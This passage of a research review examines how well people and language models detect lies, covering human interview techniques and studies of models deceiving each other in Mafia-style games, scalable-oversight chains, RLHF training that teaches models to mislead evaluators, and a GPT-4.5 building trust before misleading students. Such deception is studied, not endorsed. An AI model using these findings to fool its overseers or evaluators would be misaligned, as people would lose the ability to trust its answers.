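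Aldert Vrij, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin (2015) argued in *Problems in Expert Deception Detection and the Risk of False Confessions* that the experiments didn't remove the concerns in the paper's title. The objection is serious because an interviewer who presses people to confess may get confessions from guilty and innocent people alike. An innocent student who has played a trivia game has little reason to give in, but a frightened suspect who has spent hours in a police station may see confessing as the only way out. A method that is nearly perfect with students could therefore produce false confessions from suspects.

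It is also hard to say how much the experts' expertise contributed, because the experiments had no comparison group of ordinary people who conducted the same interviews with the same knowledge of the game. The experts knew how someone could have cheated and could ask about it, and most of the people they interviewed were probably inexperienced at hiding it. Any of these factors could account for a large part of the success. The results show convincingly that active questioning can work very well in this setting. They are much weaker evidence that only experts can do it, and almost no evidence on whether a more intelligent questioner would do better than a less intelligent one with the same preparation.

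### Keeping evidence back

Interviewers who have evidence can test a suspect's story against it before they reveal it. Suppose someone has stolen a wallet from a briefcase, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If they begin by mentioning the fingerprints, a guilty suspect can say that he moved the briefcase to get to a chair. An innocent suspect who did move it will say the same thing, so the fingerprints no longer help the police tell the two apart.

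If the police first ask the suspect to describe what he did in the room, he doesn't know that the briefcase matters to them. An innocent suspect will probably mention moving it, either at once or when they ask whether he touched anything. A guilty one is more likely to avoid the subject or deny touching it. His account then contradicts the fingerprints, and he has already ruled out the innocent explanation. Psychologists call this method the strategic use of evidence.

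In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees each interview one of 82 people who were either lying or telling the truth about a mock crime. Half of the trainees had learned how to use the evidence strategically. They judged 35 of their 41 interviews correctly (85.4%), while the other trainees judged 23 of 41 correctly (56.1%).

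The trained and untrained interviewers both had the evidence, but having it wasn't enough to detect lies reliably. The untrained interviewers did barely better than people who watch strangers on video. The trained ones did better because their questions led liars to contradict facts that the liars didn't know the police had. This supports the view that more capable observers detect more lies, if capability includes knowing a good method. But the two groups had the same occupation and differed in whether they had learned this technique, so general intelligence can't plausibly explain the difference of 29 percentage points between them.

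The method also depends on what the liar can work out. A suspect who thinks of the fingerprints in advance can mention the briefcase unprompted, just as an innocent person would. To do this, the suspect has to consider what the police know and what they expect an innocent person to volunteer, much as the child with the toy has to consider what the researcher thinks the child knows. Adults who can easily pretend they haven't seen a toy can still fail at this, because they have to guess which of many possible facts the police are holding back.

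### Making it harder to lie

An interviewer who has no evidence can instead make lying more difficult. *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (2007) gives several reasons why lying can take more mental effort than telling the truth. Liars have to invent the lie. They are also less likely than honest people to assume that others will believe them, so they control how they look and watch the interviewer for signs of doubt. If the interview becomes more demanding, liars should run out of mental capacity before honest people do.

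The paper tests this by asking people to tell their stories in reverse order. In the first experiment, 80 mock suspects lied or told the truth about a staged event, and some had to recount it in reverse. The reverse-order interviews contained more signs of lying. In the second, 55 police officers watched some of the recordings and were better at detecting lies in the reverse-order interviews. The officers' ability was the same for both kinds of interview, but recounting events in reverse had made the liars perform worse.

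Other versions of this cognitive approach encourage people to say more, or ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for. Two people who have agreed to say that they had lunch together may have rehearsed what they ate, but not where the door was in relation to their table. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection*, combined studies of all these techniques. Total accuracy averaged 71% with the cognitive approach and 56% with standard interviews. Accuracy on lies rose from 47% to 67% and accuracy on truths from 57% to 67%, so the interviewers weren't just becoming more suspicious. (The total for the cognitive approach is higher than either of its parts because not every study reported all three figures.)

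This average includes studies in which a statistical formula, rather than a person, decided who was lying. In *Does the Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection Improve the Accuracy of Human Observers?*, Erik Mac Giolla and Timothy Luke (2021) looked only at judgments made by people and found an average accuracy of about 60%. That is better than the usual 54% but well below 71%. The extra effort may create differences that most people miss but that can be detected by careful counting.

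The verifiability approach counts details that someone could check, such as a card payment or a conversation with a named friend. Liars want to sound detailed without saying anything an investigator could disprove, so they should offer fewer checkable details than honest people. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021) pooled experiments on this approach in *Discriminating Deceptive From Truthful Statements Using the Verifiability Approach* and found a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the counts for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives an accuracy of only about 60%.

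The count alone therefore isn't a reliable lie detector, but it does point to details an investigator can follow up. A bank's record of a payment is far stronger evidence than a suspect's mention of one. A liar can respond by describing something that really happened on another day, with real places and people, so the investigator has to check the date as well as the event.

Most of these methods depend on the liar having a limitation. Asking for events in reverse order works if the liar has little mental capacity to spare, and unexpected questions work if the liar hasn't prepared for them and can't improvise. The verifiability approach differs because even a very clever liar can't create a genuine bank record by talking. But such a liar may realize which records the investigator will check and tell a story that fits them.

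Liars can prepare for a test of demeanour too. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* (Vrij and Fisher, 2020) describes an experiment in which people who smuggled an object onto a ferry felt more nervous than other passengers but looked less nervous. Observers were right only 39% of the time.

### What happens as liars improve?

A question that exposes most younger liars can stop working on older children. *Truthful but Misleading* studied how children and teenagers aged 6 to 18 who had cheated on a test explained their impossible success. Most often, they claimed they were good at the subject. Older ones were more likely to say they had been lucky or to change the topic. An observer can test a claim of knowledge by asking something else about the subject, but a claim of luck reveals little, because an honest person who guessed correctly would say the same.

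We can estimate how quickly this reduces accuracy by using the rates from the detective stories. Adults flagged 89.4% of statements with a leak and 18.3% of those without one. Suppose that a share *q* of liars leak, and that the others sound exactly like honest people. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × *q* × (0.894 − 0.183)

An observer who flags every leak and nothing else would have a balanced accuracy of ½ + *q*/2. This is also the total variation limit, since honest people in the example never leak.

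| Share of liars who leak | Ordinary adult | Perfect reader | Benefit of perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.5% | 100% | 14.5 points |
| 50% | 67.8% | 75% | 7.2 points |
| 20% | 57.1% | 60% | 2.9 points |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A better observer can gain 14.5 points when every liar leaks, but even a perfect one can gain about 3 at most when only one in five does. So a gap in ability helps most when the liars are unskilled. The numbers won't be exactly the same for real liars, because some leaks are subtler than the ones in the stories and some honest people say suspicious things by accident.

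The observer can respond by asking harder questions. A seven-year-old who knows not to name the toy might still fail to explain how they knew that it played music. An observer who understands the situation well can keep finding questions that liars and honest people answer differently, which in effect raises *q* again. General ability should help most here, since it takes imagination to think of a question the liar hasn't anticipated. But none of the experiments in this section compared more and less intelligent questioners who had the same training and the same facts, so this advantage is plausible but unproven. The observer also has to know something about the situation to think of such a question, and a liar who knows more about it will be harder to surprise.

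The same arithmetic may explain why accuracy in ordinary experiments is close to 54%. An adult with the rates above would score 54% if about one liar in nine leaked and the rest were indistinguishable from honest people. Levine similarly proposes that a small proportion of people are bad liars who usually give themselves away, and that most others are fairly good at lying.

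## Do stronger language models catch weaker ones in games of deception?

Experiments with people can cover only a narrow range of observers. Researchers can compare police officers with students, but they can't make an observer much more intelligent and repeat the experiment with everything else unchanged. They can come close with language models by swapping one model for a stronger one and keeping the rules, instructions and evidence the same.

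Party games such as Mafia are a convenient way to test this. In Mafia, a moderator secretly makes a few players mafiosi and the rest villagers. Each night, the mafiosi kill a villager. Each day, the survivors discuss who the mafiosi might be and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win by eliminating every mafioso, and the mafiosi win once they make up half of the survivors. Werewolf is the same game with werewolves in place of mafiosi. *AVCORP* (2026) describes such games as natural tests of deception because the players have unequal information.

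Because the experimenter knows every role, these games avoid much of the usual difficulty in establishing what a model believes. If a model is told that it is the mafioso and then tells the others that it's a villager, it is contradicting something it has just read. But the rules require it to deceive, so these games measure how well models can mislead others, not how often they would choose to.

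### Every model against every other

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested 14 language models in games of Mafia with one mafioso and five villagers. In each game, one model controlled the mafioso and one controlled the villagers. Every model played both roles against every model, which produced a 14-by-14 grid of win rates. The researchers used these win rates to calculate two Elo ratings for each model, one as the villagers and one as the mafioso.

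They then compared these with the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The Arena ratings ranged from 1103 for a small version of Llama 3.2 to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

Both Mafia ratings rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, so on average stronger villagers were better at beating a given mafioso, and weaker mafiosi were easier for given villagers to beat. The experiment therefore supports both predictions of the everyday assumption.

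The line was also steeper for villagers than for mafiosi, so ability helped detection more than deception. As an invented example, suppose that 100 points of general ability add 80 points to a model's rating as the villagers and 40 points to its rating as the mafioso. If two evenly matched sides each gain 200 points of general ability, the villagers' rating rises by 80 points more than the mafioso's, and their chance of winning rises from 50% to 61%.

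The difference in slopes may partly come from the number of players on each side, since upgrading the villagers' model improves five players and upgrading the mafioso's model improves only one. Five better players can also win more often by sharing information and agreeing on whom to vote for, even if none of them is much better at recognizing a lie.

Some of the conversations are sophisticated. In one game played entirely by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a villager asked the mafioso what she would do differently if she were the mafioso. It was a good question, but the mafioso was capable enough to see the danger in it and avoided it by objecting that any answer would make her look more suspicious. Another villager accepted this as a valid concern.

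### How a gap in ability becomes a win rate

If the villagers have a rating of *R*ᵥ and the mafioso has a rating of *R*ₘ, the Elo formula gives the villagers' chance of winning as

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ₘ − *R*ᵥ)/400))

If the ratings are equal, *p* is 50%. If the villagers are 200 points ahead, *p* = 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or 76%. If they are 400 points ahead, *p* = 1/(1 + 10^−1), or 91%.

These are ratings in the game, though, and a gap in general ability can turn into a much smaller gap in the game, depending on the slope of the line. The table shows what happens to a 400-point gap in general ability for several invented slopes, assuming that two equally capable models would each win half the time and that the slope is the same for both roles.

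| Slope | Gap in game ratings | Stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 64% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

So if general ability has little effect on a game, a very capable observer may have only a modest advantage over a much less capable liar. The rules can also favour one side. The villagers' win rates varied widely between pairings, from about 20% to 100% on Engels and colleagues' colour scale.

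The relationship can't be linear at every level of ability. Engels and colleagues propose that performance in a game has three phases. Models below some level of ability can't play at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, performance rises steadily until the models play as well as the game allows, and then extra ability stops helping. The researchers found all three phases when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Children's ability to notice a simple semantic leak seems to level off in a similar way.

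### When the deceiver is the stronger model

Engels and colleagues focused mainly on weak-to-strong oversight, in which the observer is less capable than the deceiver. They estimate that when the deceiver is 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who would be right half the time by guessing at random.

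For these estimates, Engels and colleagues imagine a chain of oversight rather than having the weakest model oversee the strongest one directly. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the model that people want to control. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. The researchers choose the number of steps that maximizes this product.

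Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities for failure. In an even game with a slope of 1 for both roles, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, but the chance that both succeed is lower than for the single step, at 5.8%.

Now suppose that the rules favour the overseer by 400 points. A single step succeeds 50% of the time, because the overseer's advantage exactly offsets the deceiver's greater ability. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each, so each step succeeds 76% of the time and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. A three-step chain succeeds 56% of the time. A chain therefore helps only slightly in this game, and two steps are better than three.

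This makes the 51.7% figure for debate harder to interpret. If it came from a single step, the judge would be hardly better than chance, but if it came from two equally difficult steps, each judge would have to be right about 72% of the time.

Both figures are also extrapolations. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so no pair had a 400-point gap. The estimates assume that the lines stay straight outside the measured range and that a model becomes trustworthy once a weaker one has overseen it successfully. They are useful mainly as a warning that an overseer can fail most of the time even in a game where ability helps detection more than deception.

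### Innocents and killers in *Hoodwinked*

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), an earlier experiment, reports results separately for each pair of models. Four players, one of them a killer, were placed in a house where they had to find a key to escape. After each murder, the survivors each made a statement and then voted on whom to banish. The models were two versions of GPT-3 (Ada and Curie), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each pairing of one model as the killer and one as the innocents played 50 or 100 games.

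Averaged over model pairings, the innocents banished the killer in 61% of games when the more advanced model played the innocents, 39% when the same model played both sides, and 28% when the less advanced model played the innocents.

| Killer | GPT-3 innocents | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 innocents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 44% banished | 70% banished |
| GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 20% banished | 40% banished |

Newer models playing innocents banished the killer 20 to 26 percentage points more often than GPT-3 did. Newer models also avoided banishment 24 to 30 points more often when playing the killer. When newer models played both roles, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

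O'Gara emphasizes the killers' results. More advanced killers were less likely to be banished in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because they were more persuasive in discussions. They were no more careful about witnesses, who were present at about a fifth of the murders whether the killer was more or less advanced. But the table shows that innocents improved nearly as much as killers. The experiment is therefore evidence that more advanced models are better at both deceiving and detecting deception, and only weak evidence that deception improves faster than detection.

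Some of the improvement among innocents came from using evidence they already had, which has little to do with detecting lies. When GPT-3 Curie had witnessed the murder, it voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% after one. GPT-3.5 always voted for the killer it had seen. The weaker model sometimes failed to use decisive evidence in its own instructions, and talking to the killer made this worse. A competent observer wouldn't make that mistake, so we shouldn't expect the same gain from replacing a strong model with an even stronger one.

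### Strong models that are poor detectors

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to a single decision. The game has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the first night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The remaining villager then listens to two rounds of discussion, in which the detective can name the mafioso and the mafioso nearly always responds by accusing the detective. If the detective and the mafioso vote against each other, the villager's vote decides the game.

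Ten models played 14,000 games. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6%, about the same as guessing. That gap is far larger than the real differences in ability between people who judge recordings. The villager also has more information than someone judging a recording of a stranger, because an honest detective has a specific discovery to report.

But the best detectors weren't the most capable models overall. Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model, did much better than Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are far less capable at most tasks. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 told the detective that her certainty was compelling and that it was leaning towards believing her, then voted to arrest her. The straight line that Engels and colleagues found describes an average over models, and individual models can be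 far from it. Costa and Vicente used the same instructions for nearly all their games, so different wording might shrink some of these differences.

They also found that a simple formula predicts the results well. If *P* is the mafioso's chance of winning, then

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. If *m* − *d* is −1, raising *v* from 1 to 2 makes the villager right more often and cuts the mafioso's win rate from 27% to 12%. But if *m* − *d* is +1, the same change raises the mafioso's win rate from 73% to 88%.

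So being more responsive to arguments makes an observer easier to fool when the liar argues better than the honest person. In this model, the villager can recognize a lie only by who argues better. That is a simplification, and Costa and Vicente say their formula is less accurate when the gap in skill is large. Still, the model suggests that a capable observer could do badly by paying close attention to an argument that a less capable observer would have ignored.

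The detective also affected the outcome, because even villagers who are good at detecting lies can't use evidence that only the detective has and doesn't share. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed its information in the first round in 99.8% of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games.

### Are models better at lying than at detecting lies?

Several other studies have concluded that language models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had models play a text version of the video game of that name, in which a few impostors try to kill the crew without being identified. It introduced a "Deception Elo" to measure the models' skill as impostors. The paper's summary suggests that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not because they are better at detecting deception. The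 version presented at NeurIPS covers 18 models.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection. It cites *The Traitors*, a 2025 simulation by Pedro Curvo, as evidence that GPT-4 was good at deceiving others but was easily deceived. The paper then reports 100 games of Werewolf, each with two werewolves and six other players. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was.

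The werewolves won 70% of the games. The other players' suspicion scores had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.58 at picking out deceptive statements. Agarwal and colleagues report an accuracy of 52%, but their counts of correct and incorrect verdicts give 57%. By those counts, players flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the others, for a d-prime of about 0.33, which is poor but slightly better than the 0.20 for people judging strangers. A player who flagged every statement would have matched the reported precision of 71% to 73%, because about 72% of the judged statements were deceptive.

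The labels may explain part of the poor performance. Ordinary villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%, although villagers have no secret role to hide. Many of these statements probably hedged or left something out, and an observer could reasonably treat them as honest. The players did learn something about who the werewolves were, as average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%.

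In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) asked GPT-4-Turbo to read transcripts of Mafia games, some played by copies of GPT-4o and others by people, and name the two mafiosi. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the GPT-4o games and 58.6% of the human games. Random guesses would have done so in 37.8% and 40.3%, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived more effectively than people did.

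The evidence for this is thin. The percentages come from 111 and 87 partial transcripts of 35 and 28 games, cut off after different numbers of days. Even if every transcript were a separate game, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of about 7 points. After four days, the detector instead did better on the models' games (78% compared with 62.5%), but only 17 games lasted that long. The models' games were also about 70 times as long in words, because GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six. That much text may have made the useful clues harder for the detector to pick out, even if the models were no better at lying.

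These results contradict Engels and colleagues less directly than they might seem to. Agarwal and colleagues didn't pair strong models with weak ones, and Kao and colleagues used the same detector throughout. A model can be bad at detecting an equally capable model's lies and still catch a much weaker one. The finding in *Among Us* is a more serious challenge because, as models improve, they seem to get better mostly at deceiving rather than at detecting deception.

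### Winning without spotting a lie

Part of the disagreement comes from using wins to measure lie detection. Skill at lying and skill at detecting lies have no common unit, so a high win rate for the werewolves could mean that they lie well, that the other players judge badly, or that the rules favour werewolves.

The rules can strongly affect who wins. The game in *WOLF* had two werewolves and six other players. If the werewolves killed someone every night, the doctor never saved anyone, and the group exiled a random player every day, the werewolves would win 77% of games without telling a convincing lie. The actual rules were more complicated, since an exile needed a majority and some games ended without a winner. Still, a 70% win rate is no evidence that the werewolves were particularly good at deception.

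The same calculation for Mafia with five villagers and one mafioso gives a very different result. If the first killing comes before the first vote, five players are left and a random vote eliminates the mafioso one time in five. If it doesn't, another killing leaves three players, and the next random vote succeeds one time in three. The villagers' chance of winning is

1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 47%

If the villagers were twice as likely to choose the mafioso at each vote, they would win 80% of games. A fairly modest ability to identify the mafioso can produce a high win rate because the villagers get two chances.

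Players can also win without identifying anyone. The crew in Among Us can win by completing all its tasks (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026), and the innocents in *Hoodwinked* can win by finding the key and escaping. A model that detects lies well but navigates badly might lose such games. Deceivers can also win without lying. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study by Milkowski and Weninger in which impostors in Among Us relied on vague statements rather than outright lies. An observer can suspect a vague statement but can't prove it false.

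### Numbers, evidence and older models

The size of the group affects how much each observer's ability matters. If five observers judged one suspect with 60% accuracy and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 68% of the time. Five copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so voting would improve their accuracy less. The observers also talk to one another before voting, which lets them share what they know but gives the mafioso a chance to mislead all of them at once.

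In *Hoodwinked*, discussion helped the innocents banish the killer. When GPT-3.5 played every role, they succeeded in 32% of games without discussion and 43% with it. For GPT-3 Curie, discussion raised the rate from 33% to 55%. Players who hadn't seen the murder learned enough from the others to outweigh the effect of the killer's lies, even though discussion made Curie's eyewitnesses less reliable.

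Those gains depend on somebody having hard evidence to share. A witness in *Hoodwinked* or a detective in Costa and Vicente's game knows who is guilty, and the other players only have to decide whether to believe them. In the plain Mafia that Engels and colleagues used, nobody investigates anyone, so the villagers must rely mostly on what people say, how they vote and who dies. When there is evidence, a strong observer benefits mainly by recognizing it and not being talked out of it. Without evidence, the observer has to find contradictions or revealing answers, which a capable deceiver can avoid. Studies that mix these situations will therefore get different results for how much ability helps.

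Most of the models are also old. O'Gara tested GPT-3, which could lose track of a murder described in its instructions. The strongest model in Engels and colleagues' experiment was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and Kao and colleagues used GPT-4o for all their players. If the three-phase account is right, today's models could be on a different part of the curve. Either detection or deception might already have stopped improving in a game as simple as Mafia.

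More recent rankings can't settle this. Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added Werewolf to their Game Arena in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all of the Arena's rankings. Strong models evidently still do well at Werewolf, but a player needs to lie in some games and detect lies in others, so an overall ranking doesn't show which skill put these models on top.

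## Can people spot a language model's lies, and can models spot people's?

When a person and a language model try to deceive each other, it's often unclear which of them is more capable. The model may be far better at physics than the student it is advising, but it can't check the student's account of last weekend with the student's friends. We therefore need to know what each side was good at and what the observer could check before we can use an experiment to test the everyday assumption that more capable observers detect the lies of less capable agents.

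### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without telling any model to lie. RLHF is a common training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. The reward usually comes from an automatic score that imitates human approval, because asking people every time is expensive.

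One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. For each question, one of 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could consult the passage. Another model wrote programs. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run it.

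Training hardly made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved more of their answers. In one version of the reading task, evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. After training, 58.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. When evaluators judged programs, they approved wrong answers more often too, by 18 percentage points.

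The programming task shows how this can happen without any intention to deceive. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Training then favoured programs whose faults simple tests don't reveal.

The experiment doesn't show that the models believed their wrong answers were false, so these were errors and not lies. But the result counts against the idea that capable observers recognize when less capable agents say something false. Both models had only seven billion parameters, and the readers probably understood the passages better than the models did. The passages also contained decisive evidence, since panels of people without a time limit had found the right answers in them, but the readers didn't have enough time to use it.

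Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested deliberately wrong answers in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They asked 1,192 Americans to rate how true 20 headlines or trivia statements seemed, then showed them an AI system's verdict on each and let them change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had written for it. Participants couldn't ask the system questions. Wrong verdicts with reasons were more persuasive than either wrong verdicts alone or honest explanations.

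GPT-3 was far less capable than the people it misled, although the researchers helped it by selecting its better explanations. People who did well on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers weren't reliably harder to mislead. But people found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, meaning the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true.

However, some of the labels may be wrong. The paper's example labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other trivia items have the same problem, some of the "deceptive" explanations were convincing because they were correct.

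### Arguing with a model that is lying

Later experiments let people reply. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers earned money for right answers and knew that the persuader might be unhelpful, but they were not allowed to search the web.

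| Quiz takers' partner | Accuracy when partner argued for right answer | Accuracy when partner argued for wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| None | – | – | 70.2% |

Quiz takers did no better with a persuader than alone. Someone who always knew whether the persuader was lying could have scored 100%, by accepting honest advice and choosing the opposite of dishonest advice. People gained from Claude's honest arguments but lost slightly more from its dishonest ones. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3's dishonest arguments lowered accuracy by 17.5 points compared with working alone.

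Quiz takers became harder to fool. Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't change significantly. This is probably because people knew some of the answers. After staying at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience barely reduced how often people followed human persuaders, so the drop isn't just because confident people are harder to persuade.

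Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this kind of learning directly. Psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. The students could ask it anything but couldn't look anything up. In the first experiment, they got 49% of the questions right before the discussions, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked to, so it was more capable than the students it was trying to persuade.

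The third experiment had 420 students. The last question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. On the four earlier questions, the model had been right every time for some students and wrong every time for the others. The experiment also varied whether students saw the correct answer after each question, and whether they had a conversation with the model or only read a one-line hint naming its answer. The table shows the share of students who ended up choosing the wrong answer.

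| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust a model that had misled them four times. Without it, the model's record made no significant difference. But feedback also made students more trusting of a model that was honest until the last question, much like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn. When that model misled them, two-thirds gave up an answer they had been almost certain of. These two effects of feedback roughly cancelled out. Averaged over both records, the model misled 44% of students in conversations with feedback and 43% in those without it.

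The model was also more persuasive in conversation, misleading 42% of the students who talked to it, compared with 17% of those who read a hint. Asking questions worked well for the experts in the trivia-game interviews, but they knew how someone could have cheated. The students had little to check the model's answers against, so a conversation mainly gave it more chances to persuade them.

The students also couldn't tell lies from errors. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, students whose model had been wrong four times were about equally inclined to think that it was making mistakes (average rating 5.7) and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Recognizing that an adviser is unreliable is often enough to stop people following bad advice, even if they can't tell whether it is lying.

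### Questioning two suspects

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) studied lie detection through a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an incident such as an offensive email. One copy had to answer truthfully, while the other was free to lie. Players could ask each copy up to four questions before choosing which one to shut down. They picked the deceptive copy in 56.6% of 415 games.

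Because every game paired a deceptive sender with an honest one, this percentage is the same kind of measurement as AUROC. It's almost identical to the 0.56 for people judging strangers on video, although the players could ask questions. Players who asked all eight questions did no better than average. Those who directly accused one of the copies were right less often than those who didn't (51% compared with 60%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds. None of the players had records to check, so a consistent false alibi was as convincing as a true one.

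But the copies spoke differently. The deceptive one asked the player three times as many questions as the honest one and hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17%. A simple statistical formula based on such habits identified the deceptive copy 75.6% of the time. Even picking the copy that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

The formula had an advantage over the players because it was fitted to many other games with the same model and the same three stories. The patterns it relied on may not hold elsewhere. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, for example, Claude hedged less than the human persuaders, so anyone who treated hedging as a sign of lying would have been inclined to trust Claude more.

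### Models judging people

When the model is the observer, it usually has more general knowledge than the person it's judging. But in most studies it only reads a transcript and can't ask questions.

*To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023) gave models transcripts of 150 games from an American television show of the 1950s. In each game, three contestants claim to be the same person, such as Edmund Hillary, whose face few Americans knew. The real one must answer truthfully, but the two impostors can lie. Four judges question them and vote on who is real, and the contestants share a prize for every wrong vote.

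The judges were right 41.3% of the time, while guessing would give 33.3%. GPT-4 scored 34.7% when the researchers asked it to pick the real person, and 39.3% when they first had it mark each exchange for contradictions with known facts, vague answers, overconfidence and half-truths. Over 150 games, guessing would give scores with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, so even 39.3% isn't clearly better than guessing.

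General knowledge should help in this game. In one transcript about a vet, an impostor suggested treating a common chicken disease by breaking the chicken's neck. But the human judges could also choose the questions and see and hear the contestants. In one game, they recognized the real person's Southern accent, which the transcript didn't show.

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. The model did best on statements about friends, judging 57.7% of them correctly. People scored 51% on similar statements in Volz and colleagues' analysis. But in interviews about cheating, the model judged more than three-quarters of the interviewees to be lying. On interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, it was right only 15.9% of the time when the share of liars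 was realistic.

That very low figure probably reflects a tendency to call statements lies more than an unusual inability to tell lies from truths. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that the AI judge in one of these studies caught 85.8% of lies but recognized only 19.5% of truths. A judge with those rates would be right 53% of the time if half of the statements were lies, but only 26% if one in ten were.

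The same two researchers tested more recent models in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 written or transcribed statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgments, almost exactly the human average.

### Are models trusting or suspicious?

People judge about 57% of statements to be true when half of them are, according to Bond and DePaulo's figures. The four models judged 58.3% to be true on average. That average resembles the human truth bias, but the rates behind it varied enormously.

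*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* gave models a short account of one of seven theories of deception for each judgment. With truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest and that people tend to believe it, the models judged 88% of statements to be true. With the verifiability approach, which looks for checkable details, they judged only 32% to be true. The choice of theory affected accuracy much less, from 51% with the worst theory to 59% with the best. Giving the models relevant passages from the theorists' own papers didn't improve accuracy.

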